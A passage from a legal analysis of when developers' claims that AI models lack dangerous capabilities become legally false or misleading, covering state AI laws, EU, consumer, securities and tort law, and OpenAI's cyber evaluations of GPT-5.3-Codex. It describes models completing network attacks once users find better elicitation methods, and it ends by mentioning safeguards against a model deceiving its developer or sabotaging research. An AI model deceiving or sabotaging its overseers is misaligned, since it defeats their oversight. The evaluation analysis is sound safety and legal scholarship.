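A statement that "the model cannot do X" seems to count as a statement about risk under the Act, although a developer might argue that it is only about ability. The Act requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. According to the committee's analysis, an amendment also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk.

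The ban on false statements about a company's framework may cover some further claims. If a developer wrongly places a model below a threshold and then announces that it has followed its framework, the announcement may be false too. But the developer could reply that it followed the procedure its framework required and got the wrong answer. It could also point out that the Act defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so the parts of its policy on lesser harms may not count.

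### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment largely copied California's approach, and the current text, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), contains the same two bans and the same exception as SB 53.

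According to National Law Review, the original Act barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents that the Act required. Its penalty clause, published in Counsel Stack's *§ 1422 — Violations* (2026), set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended version makes a violation easier to prove because the attorney general no longer has to show that the developer knew the claim was false. It also covers statements outside the required documents, such as interviews. But it no longer mentions omissions, and the maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only large developers face these penalties.

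The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could therefore ask developers for more detail about their tests than the Act requires.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same definition of catastrophic risk, bans and exception, and its penalties match New York's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The main difference is that large developers must have a yearly independent audit from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says this has no equivalent in California or New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the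 audit to cover compliance with the whole section that contains the bans. Read literally, this requires the auditor to consider whether the developer's statements about catastrophic risk were false or misleading. The auditor can also see unredacted documents, which outside researchers usually cannot.

The New York and Illinois acts both state that they create no right for private parties to sue. California's act allows only the attorney general to seek its civil penalty but contains no such general statement. Private groups have still sued AI companies. In November 2026, a coalition sued five of them to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). None of the three state acts provides for a halt to development as a remedy for a false statement.

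### Attempts to override the state laws

Congress could displace all three acts, but it had not done so by early December 2026. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot itself repeal them.

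In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to do this (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the Colorado law, but the state rewrote it before any court ruled.

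The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, poses a more direct threat to state laws. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the original text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A ban on false statements about risk might count as such an obligation. The bill would leave generally applicable law alone, so consumer protection claims would survive. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

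The acts may also be vulnerable under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, is challenging a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The trial court refused to suspend that law, and the company appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for SpaceXAI could also undermine SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

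Such a ruling would threaten the duties to publish more than the bans on false statements, because SpaceXAI objects to being forced to speak, and American courts give little protection to misleading commercial speech. But without a duty to publish, a developer could avoid the bans by not discussing catastrophic risk.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act mainly covers what developers tell regulators. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose AI models. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's original timetable allowed the Commission to impose these fines from 2 August 2026.

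This provision covers a false claim of absence in an answer to the Commission, but not one that appears only on a company's website. The word "incomplete" could also cover a literally true claim about how a model performed in tests. For example, if a developer told the Commission that its model had failed every simulated attack, but left out that each attempt stopped at a low token budget, the answer might well be incomplete.

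The AI Act also regulates the tests. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using protocols that reflect the state of the art, and providers can also be fined under Article 101 for failing to do so. A developer that runs a weak test could therefore break EU law even if it reports the result truthfully. The Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and its definition of that risk sets no minimum number of deaths.

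### Consumer protection law

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and concerns something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone suffered a loss. It also expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before making them.

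Section 5 fits some absence claims better than others. A bank choosing a programming assistant may care whether the model can attack its network. It is less obvious that customers choose a chatbot because it cannot help make a biological weapon, since the potential victims are mostly other people. The company could then argue that the claim, even if false, did not affect anyone's purchase.

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, and it usually cannot impose a fine for a first deceptive claim. It can order the company to stop and seek penalties if the company breaks the order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court limited the FTC's power to recover customers' money, but the agency can still seek refunds through a slower procedure when the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

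States have their own consumer statutes, and many allow customers to sue. California's Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Under its "unlawful" branch, a plaintiff can base a claim on a violation of another statute. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed customers to base their claim on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed the provision that let them sue under it directly.

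A customer might try the same with SB 53, which preserves remedies under existing law. The developer would answer that legislators meant only the attorney general to enforce the bans. Even if the customer won that argument, they would need to show that the false claim cost them money or property. They could then obtain an injunction or their money back, but not damages. Prosecutors do not need to show such a loss and can seek up to $2,500 per violation.

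New York's General Business Law bans deceptive practices and lets injured people sue without proving that they relied on the claim. Courts have generally confined it to "consumer-oriented" conduct, which could exclude a technical report written mainly for researchers and officials. Recent legislation declared an end to such limits on the attorney general, but a later amendment repealed that declaration, as Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* explains. Repealing a statement of purpose does not necessarily restore the limits, but it gives defendants an argument that they still apply.

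### Securities law

Investors may care more than customers whether an absence claim is true, because a dangerous capability can delay a release or require expensive safeguards. Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, bans untrue statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. It also bans half-truths, which mislead by leaving out facts. The rule is not limited to financial documents, so a claim in a system card could qualify if investors would reasonably rely on it.

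The hardest element to prove is scienter, meaning that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless about the truth. A developer whose honest test missed a capability lacks scienter. One that published a flat denial after its own staff reported successful attacks may have it. Private plaintiffs also have to show that they relied on the claim and that its falsity caused their loss. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let investors in an efficient public market presume reliance, because the share price reflects public statements. Investors in a privately held AI company can't use that presumption, so they must prove they relied on the claim themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, can sue without proving reliance or loss.

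Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is much stricter. It applies to the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. If that document contained an untrue statement of material fact when it took effect, buyers of the registered shares can generally sue without proving reliance or scienter. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot.

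Suppose a developer writes in its registration statement that its model cannot automate a cyberattack, but the model can, and careful tests missed the capability. SB 53's exception would protect the developer, and a Rule 10b-5 claim would fail for lack of scienter. The developer could still be liable under Section 11 if the statement was material and its shares fell, though it could reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the fall. Section 11 would not apply if the statement was true when the document took effect and became false only after later training.

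### Tort law

The three state acts and the EU fines do not compensate people harmed by a misused model. A fraud claim requires that the speaker made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, and that reliance on it caused harm. Negligent misrepresentation requires only a lack of reasonable care, but when the loss is purely financial, courts usually limit the claim to people the speaker meant to guide.

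Reliance is a serious obstacle for the victims of an attack, who have probably never read a system card. But sometimes someone else's reliance on the claim is enough. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), the California Supreme Court allowed a student to sue school districts whose glowing references had helped a man with a history of complaints get a job at her school, where he allegedly assaulted her. The new employer, not the student, had relied on the references. Similarly, if a laboratory removed a safeguard because a developer had declared its model harmless, and people died as a result, their families might argue that the laboratory's reliance was enough. They would still have to show that the claim caused the deaths.

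A failure-to-warn claim requires a danger that the manufacturer knew or should have known about, an inadequate warning, and harm that a proper warning would have prevented. It does not require a false statement, but an absence claim can be evidence that the warning was inadequate, since users would take it to mean there is nothing to guard against. A failure-to-warn claim is strongest when the injured person is a customer, such as a business whose own AI agent unexpectedly attacks its systems. It is weaker when a terrorist uses a model to help make a weapon, because warning the terrorist about that capability would protect nobody. Claimants may also have to persuade a court that an AI model is a product, and that a criminal's decision to misuse it does not break the chain of causation.

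### The laws compared

The entries for tort law describe the usual American rules, which vary between states.

| Law | Statement covered | State of mind required | Who can sue | Harm or reliance | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management; for large developers, also about following their own framework | None stated, but an exception covers reasonable statements in good faith | Attorney general | Neither | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
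| RAISE (New York, from 1 January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Attorney general | Neither | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large developers only |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from 1 January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Attorney general | Neither | Same as RAISE |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied to the Commission | Intent or negligence | The Commission imposes fines itself | Neither | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
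| FTC Act, Section 5 | Deceptive claims that matter to customers | None | FTC | Neither, but the claim must be likely to mislead | Order to stop; penalties for breaking it; refunds in some cases |
| Unfair Competition Law (California) | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | None in general, though a borrowed statute may require one | Public prosecutors; people who lost money or property | Private plaintiffs must show a loss, and reliance if they allege deception | Injunction; money back; up to $2,500 per violation in public suits |
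| General Business Law (New York) | Deceptive consumer-oriented practices | None | Attorney general; injured people | Private plaintiffs must show injury but not reliance | Injunction; damages; civil penalties in public suits |
| Rule 10b-5 | Untrue statements and half-truths connected with trading in securities | Intent or recklessness | Investors who bought or sold; SEC | Investors must show both; the SEC need show neither | Damages; penalties in SEC cases |
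| Section 11 | Untrue or misleading statements in a registration statement | None for the issuer; other defendants can prove reasonable care | Buyers of the registered shares | Usually no reliance; damages depend on a loss in value | Damages, limited by the offering price |
| Misrepresentation (tort) | False statements on which someone relies | Knowledge or recklessness for fraud; lack of reasonable care for negligence | People harmed, within limits | Both, though another person's reliance may be enough for physical injury | Damages |
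| Failure to warn (tort) | Missing or inadequate warnings | The maker knew or should have known of the danger | People harmed | Harm that an adequate warning would have prevented | Damages |

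## When is a mistaken claim of absence legally misleading?

Courts judge a statement by the facts at the time the speaker made it. If users discover in June that a model can attack a network by itself, the discovery is evidence, sometimes conclusive, of what the model could already do in February, but it does not make a February denial false if the denial was true at the time. American judges also reject "fraud by hindsight", the argument that a speaker was dishonest merely because things turned out badly.

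Whether a claim is misleading is a separate question from what the developer knew or should have found out. The second question matters for fraud, negligence and SB 53's good-faith exception, but not for a company's own liability under Section 11. A developer can be liable even if nobody ever shows that the model had the capability, because a claim can mislead readers about the evidence behind it.

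### What an opinion implies

A developer might put "we believe" in front of an absence claim to protect itself. The leading authority on how far this works is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in the registration statement for a share sale that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued under Section 11.

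The Court first asked whether the statement was false. It imagined a chief executive who announces that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a rival released a sharper television last month, she has made an untrue statement of fact, even if she does not know about it. If she had said "I believe", her statement would have been true so long as she did believe it, because she would have been admitting that she might be wrong. The funds did not dispute that Omnicare was sincere, so its opinion was not a false statement of fact.

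An opinion can still contain a false fact. "I believe our televisions are the sharpest because we use a patented technology" also claims that the company uses a patented technology. Similarly, "we believe the model cannot do X because it failed every test" is false if the model passed one.

The Court then held that even a sincere opinion can mislead by omission. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" expects that the company made some meaningful legal inquiry and that the opinion fits what the company knew. A company that had consulted no lawyer, or had ignored its lawyers' advice, would mislead the investor. But investors do not expect every known fact to support an opinion. If one junior lawyer had doubts and six senior colleagues approved, the company could leave out the junior lawyer's view, even if it later proved right.

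The reader also takes account of nearby hedges and industry customs, and assumes that a precise opinion rests on more work than a vague one. To sue, an investor must identify a particular fact that the company left out. The Court sent the case back for lower courts to decide whether a lawyer's warning that a contract carried "a heightened risk" of liability was such a fact. It added that a company can avoid this kind of liability by giving the basis for its opinion or making clear how tentative the opinion is.

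This reasoning suggests that "we believe the model gives novices no meaningful uplift" would mislead if the developer had tested the model only with a multiple-choice quiz and had not disclosed that. Failing to disclose that the testers skipped fine-tuning is a harder case. Some developers' policies list fine-tuning as a way to avoid underestimating a model, which supports a reader who assumed the testers had done it. But if most developers skip it and informed readers know this, those readers cannot easily claim that they expected it. Poor testing across the industry could therefore lower the legal standard.

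Justice Scalia disagreed with the majority about omissions, arguing that someone who relies on an expert expects only the investigation the expert thought adequate. By that reasoning, a developer that sincerely thought two weeks of testing was enough would not mislead anyone about its inquiry. The majority asked what a reasonable investor would expect, and its test is the law for Section 11.

Appeals courts have extended the reasoning to Rule 10b-5, but investors have not always benefited. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), a drug company had expressed optimism about a new medicine without disclosing that American regulators had repeatedly criticised the design of its trials. The Second Circuit ruled for the company, partly because sophisticated investors know that regulators and drug makers argue about trial design. A developer that did not disclose an outside tester's criticism of its methods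 could use the same defence, at least against professional investors.

### The evidence a speaker must already have

The FTC applies a different rule, called substantiation, to advertising. Since its 1972 *Pfizer* decision, it has required companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. A company that guesses breaks this rule even if the guess turns out to be right.

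The FTC decides how much evidence is reasonable by considering the type of product and claim, the benefits of a true claim, the harm from a false one, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would require. For a claim that a model lacks a biological weapons capability, the potential harm is a reason to require strong evidence, while the cost of large human trials is a reason to require less. The FTC has not said how it would balance the two. If an advertisement refers to a particular level of support, for example by saying "tests prove," the company must have at least that much.

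In December 2024, the FTC applied the doctrine to an absence claim about AI. IntelliVision had advertised that its facial recognition software had no gender or racial bias, and the FTC alleged that the company lacked the evidence to support this. It also alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it had advertised, and lacked adequate support for its claim that photos and videos would not fool the system. The company settled, and the order forbids it to make such claims without competent and reliable testing. Because no court ruled on the complaint, the case is better evidence of the FTC's position than of how a judge would rule.

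"Bias" has several technical meanings, and IntelliVision's customers could not tell which one the company meant. Under FTC policy, if reasonable customers could understand a claim in more than one way, the company is responsible for any of those readings that is misleading. A developer that claims "no meaningful uplift" and privately defines "meaningful" as a tripling of success would have the same problem if customers took "meaningful" to mean any noticeable improvement.

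### "Tests prove"

The Lanham Act, a federal statute, lets competitors sue over false advertising. *Castrol, Inc. v. Quaker State Corp* (1992), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, concerned a television commercial claiming that "tests prove" Quaker State's motor oil protects better against wear when an engine starts. The maker of an additive in the oil had run two sets of tests. In the later set, Quaker State's oil reached distant parts of one very cold engine in 345 seconds, compared with 430 to 510 seconds for four rival oils. Only the earlier set measured wear, and it showed no significant difference between the oils after 64 starts.

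Quaker State's expert argued that oil which arrives sooner must protect better. Castrol's experts replied that oil left over from the previous run protects the engine until the new oil arrives. The trial judge believed Castrol's experts and banned the commercial, and the appeals court agreed.

Under the opinion reprinted in *False Advertising* (Beebe, 2016), what a challenger must prove depends on how the claim is worded. If a company claims that its product is better, a rival has to prove that it is not, but if the company claims that tests prove it, the rival only has to show that the tests do not. The rival can show either that the tests are too unreliable to support the conclusion or that they are reliable but measure something else, as the tests of oil flow did.

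If courts apply the Lanham Act's rule for "tests show" advertising to claims of absence, a rival could defeat the claim "our tests show that the model cannot help make a pathogen" without showing that the model can help anyone. The rival would only have to show that the tests don't support the claim, for example because 60 attempts were too few to detect a rare success, or because the tests measured textbook knowledge and not laboratory help. "The model did not help make a pathogen in our tests" is much safer because it only reports the result. The Act covers only commercial advertising and promotion, which may not include a technical system card, and it protects businesses whose commercial interests the claim harmed, not the public.

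Part of the *Castrol* decision should worry anyone who relies on courts to interpret null results. The trial judge also banned Quaker State from claiming superior protection without mentioning tests. That ban required proof that the oil was not superior, and the main direct evidence was the null result from 1987. But the 1987 report recorded marginally better results for Quaker State's oil, and the appeals court did not discuss whether 64 starts were enough to detect a modest benefit. Although the testimony about leftover oil gave the judge an independent reason for his conclusion, a court that treats a null result this way could also accept a small, inconclusive uplift trial as proof that a model is harmless.

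### Asbestos in talc

The litigation over Johnson & Johnson's baby powder involves a long argument about how sensitive the asbestos tests were. For decades the company assured the public that its talc contained no asbestos. In December 2018, Reuters reported that internal records showed that some tests between 1971 and the early 2000s had found small amounts. The share price fell by about 10 per cent on the day of the report. Johnson & Johnson replied that thousands of tests had found no asbestos, and it attributed positive results to errors or to talc that it did not use in the powder.

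The cosmetics industry's standard asbestos test, adopted in 1976, screened only for amphiboles, one family of asbestos minerals, and its X-ray step could not reliably detect them below about 0.5 per cent. Johnson & Johnson says it also used electron microscopes, which are far more sensitive. In 2019, a laboratory working for the Food and Drug Administration reported traces of chrysotile, a different kind of asbestos, in one of the company's bottles, at no more than 0.00002 per cent. The company recalled the batch, but laboratories it hired found no asbestos when they retested the bottle.

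A clean result from the X-ray test supports the claim "we found no amphibole asbestos above 0.5 per cent", but not the broader claim "our powder contains no asbestos". An AI developer makes the same jump when it moves from "the model failed at this token budget" to "the model cannot do this". A chemist can state the test's detection limit as a number, but developers rarely have an equivalent for a model, because users may find a better method of getting it to do the task.

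The litigation has not produced a rule about how sensitive a test must be. Juries have reached opposite verdicts on whether the powder caused cancer. In December 2019, a federal judge in New Jersey let investors proceed with much of a securities fraud suit over the company's assurances. In 2024, the company, without admitting wrongdoing, agreed to pay $700 million to 42 states and the District of Columbia, which had accused it of misleading customers about safety.

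### Evidence that falls short of statistical significance

A developer may have signs that a model is dangerous without having proof. In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court case, investors sued the maker of Zicam, a zinc nasal gel for colds. Doctors had told the company that some users lost their sense of smell. One researcher and a colleague had identified about ten such patients and planned to present the cases at a medical meeting. The company warned the researcher not to name it or its products. It then forecast rapid growth without mentioning the reports.

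When the press learned that the FDA was looking into complaints, Matrixx called the allegations "completely unfounded and misleading". Drug Discovery News' *To disclose or not to disclose?* reports that the company also said no clinical trial of such gels had produced a single report of a lost or weakened sense of smell. This claim covered only what trials had reported, and it may have been literally true. But according to the investors' complaint, a Matrixx vice president had told a researcher in 2002 that the company had done no studies of its own on the problem. Anyone who took the denial as evidence that somebody had looked for the harm and not found it was mistaken.

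Matrixx argued that it did not have to disclose the reports because there were too few to show a statistically significant link. The Court unanimously rejected this as a general rule. Pillsbury's *High Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Materiality Test* explains that a fact is material if it would significantly alter the "total mix" of information available to a reasonable investor. Doctors and regulators act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so investors may care about it too. But a few complaints are not automatically material. Something more is needed, which the Court said can come from "the source, content and context of the reports" (quoted in HBW Insight, 2011).

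By analogy, an anonymous screenshot of a chatbot apparently giving weapons advice would probably not be material, but a transcript that showed the ability a developer had denied, and that a respected laboratory could reproduce, probably would be. The principle also applies to trials. A developer might have a result like that of Hong and colleagues, whose main outcome was not significant but whose later analysis suggested that models probably helped novices. If the developer told investors only that the effect was "not significant", it would omit something they might well want to know. No court has decided such a case, and in *Matrixx* the court decided only that the investors' allegations were strong enough for the suit to continue.

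### Half-truths and silence

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court limited when investors can sue a company over its silence. Macquarie owned terminals that stored heavy fuel oil. An international rule was about to lower the sulphur limit for ships' fuel, which threatened demand for the storage. Investors alleged that the company violated an SEC regulation by not disclosing this trend.

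The Court unanimously held that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers untrue and misleading statements, even if another rule required the company to disclose the fact. The omission has to make something the company said misleading. In the Court's example, a child who eats a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents that he had dessert, but not if he tells them nothing. Section 11, by contrast, expressly covers the omission of facts that a company had to include in its registration statement.

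Under this rule, investors cannot use that part of Rule 10b-5 against a developer that says nothing about a model's ability to attack networks, although SB 53 may separately penalise a large developer for not publishing a required summary. A developer that reports six failed attacks and leaves out a seventh that succeeded has told a half-truth. It is less clear whether a developer misleads investors if it leaves out only that each attempt had a small token budget, because an informed reader might regard the limit as an ordinary detail or as the reason the attacks failed.

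A developer may also learn the truth after it has published a claim. Courts distinguish a duty to correct, which applies when a statement was wrong from the start, from a duty to update, which would apply when later events make a true statement misleading. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), the Seventh Circuit accepted a duty to correct and rejected a duty to update. In *Backman v. Polaroid* (1990), the First Circuit had left room for a duty to update when a statement has a clear forward-looking meaning on which people can be expected to rely. *Macquarie* did not address either duty, but defendants can cite it against both, because a company that fails to correct or update an old statement is also staying silent.

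For AI models, which of these duties applies may depend on what counts as the same model. If users need only a new tool to bring out the ability, the duty to correct arguably applies. If they have to fine-tune the model first, the developer can argue that only the weaker and more disputed duty to update could apply.

A developer that leaves a system card online does not necessarily repeat the card's claims every day. In guidance from 2008, the SEC said that keeping old material on a website does not by itself reissue it. The SEC advised companies to date old material and keep it separate from current information if readers might confuse the two. A developer that links to last year's card from its current product page might lose that protection.

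### Defined terms and vague praise

More precise terms make it easier for a plaintiff to prove that a claim was false. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a March 2025 ruling in *Shamoon v. GM*, a suit by investors in General Motors. A robotaxi run by GM's subsidiary Cruise had struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Executives had called the cars "fully driverless" and said they had "Level 4" autonomy. Cruise argued that the two phrases meant the same thing.

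The federal trial court in Michigan disagreed. It thought investors would understand "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car, which was true. But it let the claim about "Level 4" proceed, because that term comes from an engineering standard and the court could compare the cars with the definition. The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so its ruling did not establish that the statements were false.

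Like "Level 4", the claim "The model does not reach High" refers to a published definition. But each developer writes its own definition of High, so the two sides in a lawsuit would probably dispute the meaning of vague terms such as "reasonably hardened".

The court in *Shamoon* also compared what Cruise had said in public with what regulators knew. Cruise had suggested that the car stopped on impact, while reporting rules required a full account of the accident. The court found the gaps between the two large enough to support allegations of both falsity and scienter. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months. If a developer called a capability uncertain in a summary but ruled it out in a blog post, a similar comparison would help a plaintiff who could obtain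 the summary.

Puffery, or praise that no sensible buyer takes literally, is at the other extreme. In a case reprinted by Beebe, the Fifth Circuit held that the pizza chain Papa John's could use the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." by itself because nobody can measure "better". The slogan became a misleading statement of fact when the chain ran it beside claims about its rivals' dough and sauce. Pizza Hut, which had sued, still lost because it had no good evidence that the claim influenced customers. By the same logic, "our safest model yet" is probably puffery by itself, but it becomes a factual claim if the developer prints it above a chart of test results.

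### Predictions

In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour that protects public companies from private securities suits over predictions. It applies if the company labels the prediction as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew the prediction was false. According to an account on Mondaq, a federal court in California dismissed a suit in which investors accused a software company of exaggerating its AI products. The court found that some of the statements were predictions with adequate warnings, that others were puffery, and that the investors had not identified any AI feature that fell short of the company's description.

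The safe harbour gives absence claims little protection. "The model cannot do X" describes the present, and adding "actual results may differ" does not turn it into a forecast. "We do not expect anyone to get the model to do X within six months" concerns the future, but the statute mainly protects statements about a company's finances, plans and products, and a forecast of what outsiders will achieve may not qualify. The protection does not apply to initial public offerings, companies that do not file regular reports with the SEC, or suits by the SEC itself. It offers no defence under consumer law or SB 53.

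A warning can mislead if the risk has already become real. Matrixx told investors that product liability claims might harm its business, but did not tell them that two customers had already sued over their loss of smell. A developer that warns that users "may discover" dangerous abilities after its own staff have found one would be in a similar position.

### One set of facts, three wordings

Suppose that a public company spends two weeks testing whether its new model can attack a corporate network without human direction. The testers try many prompts and standard tools but do not fine-tune the model. Every attack fails, and nobody at the company has seen evidence that the model can succeed. The company publishes one of three claims:

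- flat: "The model cannot attack a corporate network on its own."
- test-bounded: "In two weeks of tests, the model did not complete an attack on a corporate network."
- opinion: "We believe that the model cannot attack a corporate network on its own."

Four months later, users with better tools get the same model to complete such attacks reliably, without changing its parameters. The example assumes that the attacks could cause enough damage to count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and that the ability matters to investors and customers. In the table, "settled" means the answer follows from an established rule, and "inference" means it extends a rule to facts that no court in the cases above considered.

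| Law | Flat | Test-bounded | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11, if the claim is in a registration statement | Liable if the share price falls as a result. Settled, once a court accepts that the model had the ability from the start | True, but perhaps a half-truth because it omits the lack of fine-tuning. Inference | Not false, because it is sincere: settled. Misleading if investors would expect fine-tuning: inference |
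| Rule 10b-5 | Not liable without intent or recklessness. Settled | Same | Same |
| FTC substantiation | Probably too little evidence for "cannot". Inference | Probably adequate if readers understand the limits. Inference | Probably needs more evidence than the tests supplied, if customers read it as a factual assurance. Inference |
| SB 53 | False, so the company needs the good-faith exception. Inference on whether two weeks was reasonable | Probably lawful, unless the omission misleads. Inference | Depends on whether courts borrow *Omnicare*. Inference |

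The company could object even to the result for the flat denial under Section 11, by arguing that "cannot" meant "cannot with the tools that exist today" and that the users' tools did not exist when it made the statement. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable investor would read the denial that way.

Under SB 53, the company would argue that it acted sincerely, it tried many prompts, and the Act sets no minimum length for testing. The state's attorney general would answer that fine-tuning was a recognised method and that a mistake could be catastrophic. If the company had promised fine-tuning in its framework, its defence would be much weaker.

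The users, however, succeeded with better tools and without fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning that the company skipped might not have revealed the ability. A person suing for negligence would have to show that better testing would have prevented the harm. SB 53 has no such requirement, since its exception depends on whether the statement was reasonable. The same is true of the FTC's rule. On this reading, skipping fine-tuning could count against the company even if doing it would not have changed the company's conclusion.

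For the opinion, the questions under *Omnicare* and SB 53 are nearly the same. If a reasonable reader would have expected a more thorough inquiry than the company made, the company will struggle to show that its statement was reasonable. The claim limited to test results is the easiest to defend, and adding "without further training of the model" would remove the most obvious objection to it.

Small changes to the facts would alter these answers. If one junior engineer had asked for time to fine-tune the model and the rest of the team had thought it unnecessary, leaving out the disagreement would probably not make the opinion misleading. This is close to the Court's example of the junior lawyer. If instead the head of testing had written that two weeks could not support any conclusion, the opinion would probably be misleading, and the flat denial might be reckless enough to satisfy Rule 10b-5.

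If an executive repeats the flat denial in an interview a week after the users publish their results, that is a new statement, and a court would judge it by what the company knew by then. The original two weeks of testing would be a poor defence if the company had received a reproducible demonstration and not checked it.

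## What has the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shown?

SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026. OpenAI said that the model did not need certain safeguards because it had not shown long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. This defence relied on an absence claim, and OpenAI had no reliable test for the ability.

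### Why OpenAI treated the model as High

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex met its definition of High, but it could not rule that out. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It chose a test for each skill and set a "canary" threshold, or early-warning level, on each. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds.

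| Test | Skill | Method | Result | Limits that OpenAI states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag puzzles | Finding and exploiting flaws | 16 attempts per puzzle, scored by the chance of a success within 12 | Same as the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex | Covers isolated skills and attack paths fixed in advance, not whole campaigns |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | 34 challenges based on real flaws in web applications, 3 attempts each | 90%, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex | Covers web applications only |
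| Cyber Range | Attacks from start to finish | 15 emulated networks; one success in 16 attempts counts as a pass | 12 passes, against 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex | Has no active defenders and less clutter than a real network |

OpenAI considers strong results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. It can therefore rate a model below High if the model falls short on one test, but passing all three does not settle the rating. This rule is safe only if a model that really is High would never fail any of the tests. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. If that judgement rested on CVE-Bench, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex fell on opposite sides of the threshold with only three percentage points between them, or about three attempts out of 102. Chance could easily produce that gap. The Cyber Range results separate the models more clearly.

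In Irregular's outside tests, GPT-5.3-Codex beat GPT-5.2-Codex on simulated network attacks, by 86 per cent to 68 per cent, and scored about the same on finding flaws and evading detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older general-purpose model, equalled or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three categories, although Irregular used different software to run the older model. Given these mixed results, "we cannot rule out High" fairly described what OpenAI knew.

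### An ability without a test

OpenAI responded to the High rating with safeguards against misuse, including training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations and checking the identity of some users. It did not apply a further set of safeguards against the model deceiving OpenAI or sabotaging research during internal use.

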